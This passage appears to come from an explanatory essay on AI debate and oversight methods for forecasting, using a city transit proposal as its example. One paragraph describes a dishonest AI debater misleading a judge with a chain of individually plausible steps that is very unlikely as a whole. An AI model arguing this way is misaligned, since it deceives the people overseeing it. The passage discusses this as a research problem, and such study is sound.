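Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing models on sets of correlated events with known outcomes, and mapping which pieces of evidence depend on one another. They also propose having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check more thoroughly. The developer would score these studies by how well another agent could use them to predict the original findings. Asking an agent to select the most important papers would be easier, but reviewers would have to trust its selection.

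### Facts that nobody has yet

In the main experiments on these methods, a person or program already had access to the deciding fact. The digit debaters saw the whole image, the amplification script could look up each shuffle, and the people checking summaries had the original text. But nobody has access to the future ridership of proposal D. Irving and colleagues observe that a useful debate about whether a coin landed heads is impossible if nobody ever reveals the coin.

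Better judgment can still improve a forecast. Suppose the available evidence, properly weighed, gives proposal D a 60% chance of attracting more passengers than C, but a rater who distrusts unfamiliar layouts puts it at 30%. The rater's average squared error is (0.3 − 0.6)² + 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33. A perfect debate would bring the rater to 60%, which would remove the 0.09 and lead the rater to choose D, making the choice right 60% of the time instead of 40%. The remaining 0.24 is uncertainty that the existing evidence does not resolve. Only new evidence, such as results from another city or from the line itself, can reduce it.

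A critic can help a lot when people neglect evidence they already have. The curriculum team in Kahneman's story included an expert who knew that similar projects took at least seven years, and a critic could have insisted that the team use that fact. When people judge an unfamiliar transit layout, they may have little neglected evidence for a critic to find.

Debate also has difficulty with forecasts that depend on a series of chance events. Irving and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater could describe a future that is plausible at each step but extremely unlikely as a whole. For example, a debater might predict ten developments in a city's growth, each with a 50% chance given the ones before. The judge would find nothing wrong with any single step, but the chance that all ten happen is about one in 1,000. Irving and colleagues had no general solution to this problem in 2018.

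They do propose that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that it is justified. A debate about proposal D might then end with both models agreeing that the evidence fits anything from 20,000 to 60,000 passengers a day, and that most of the uncertainty is about how many people would accept a change of trains. The city could test this before building the line, for instance by running a temporary bus route that requires a similar change and counting how many passengers keep using it.
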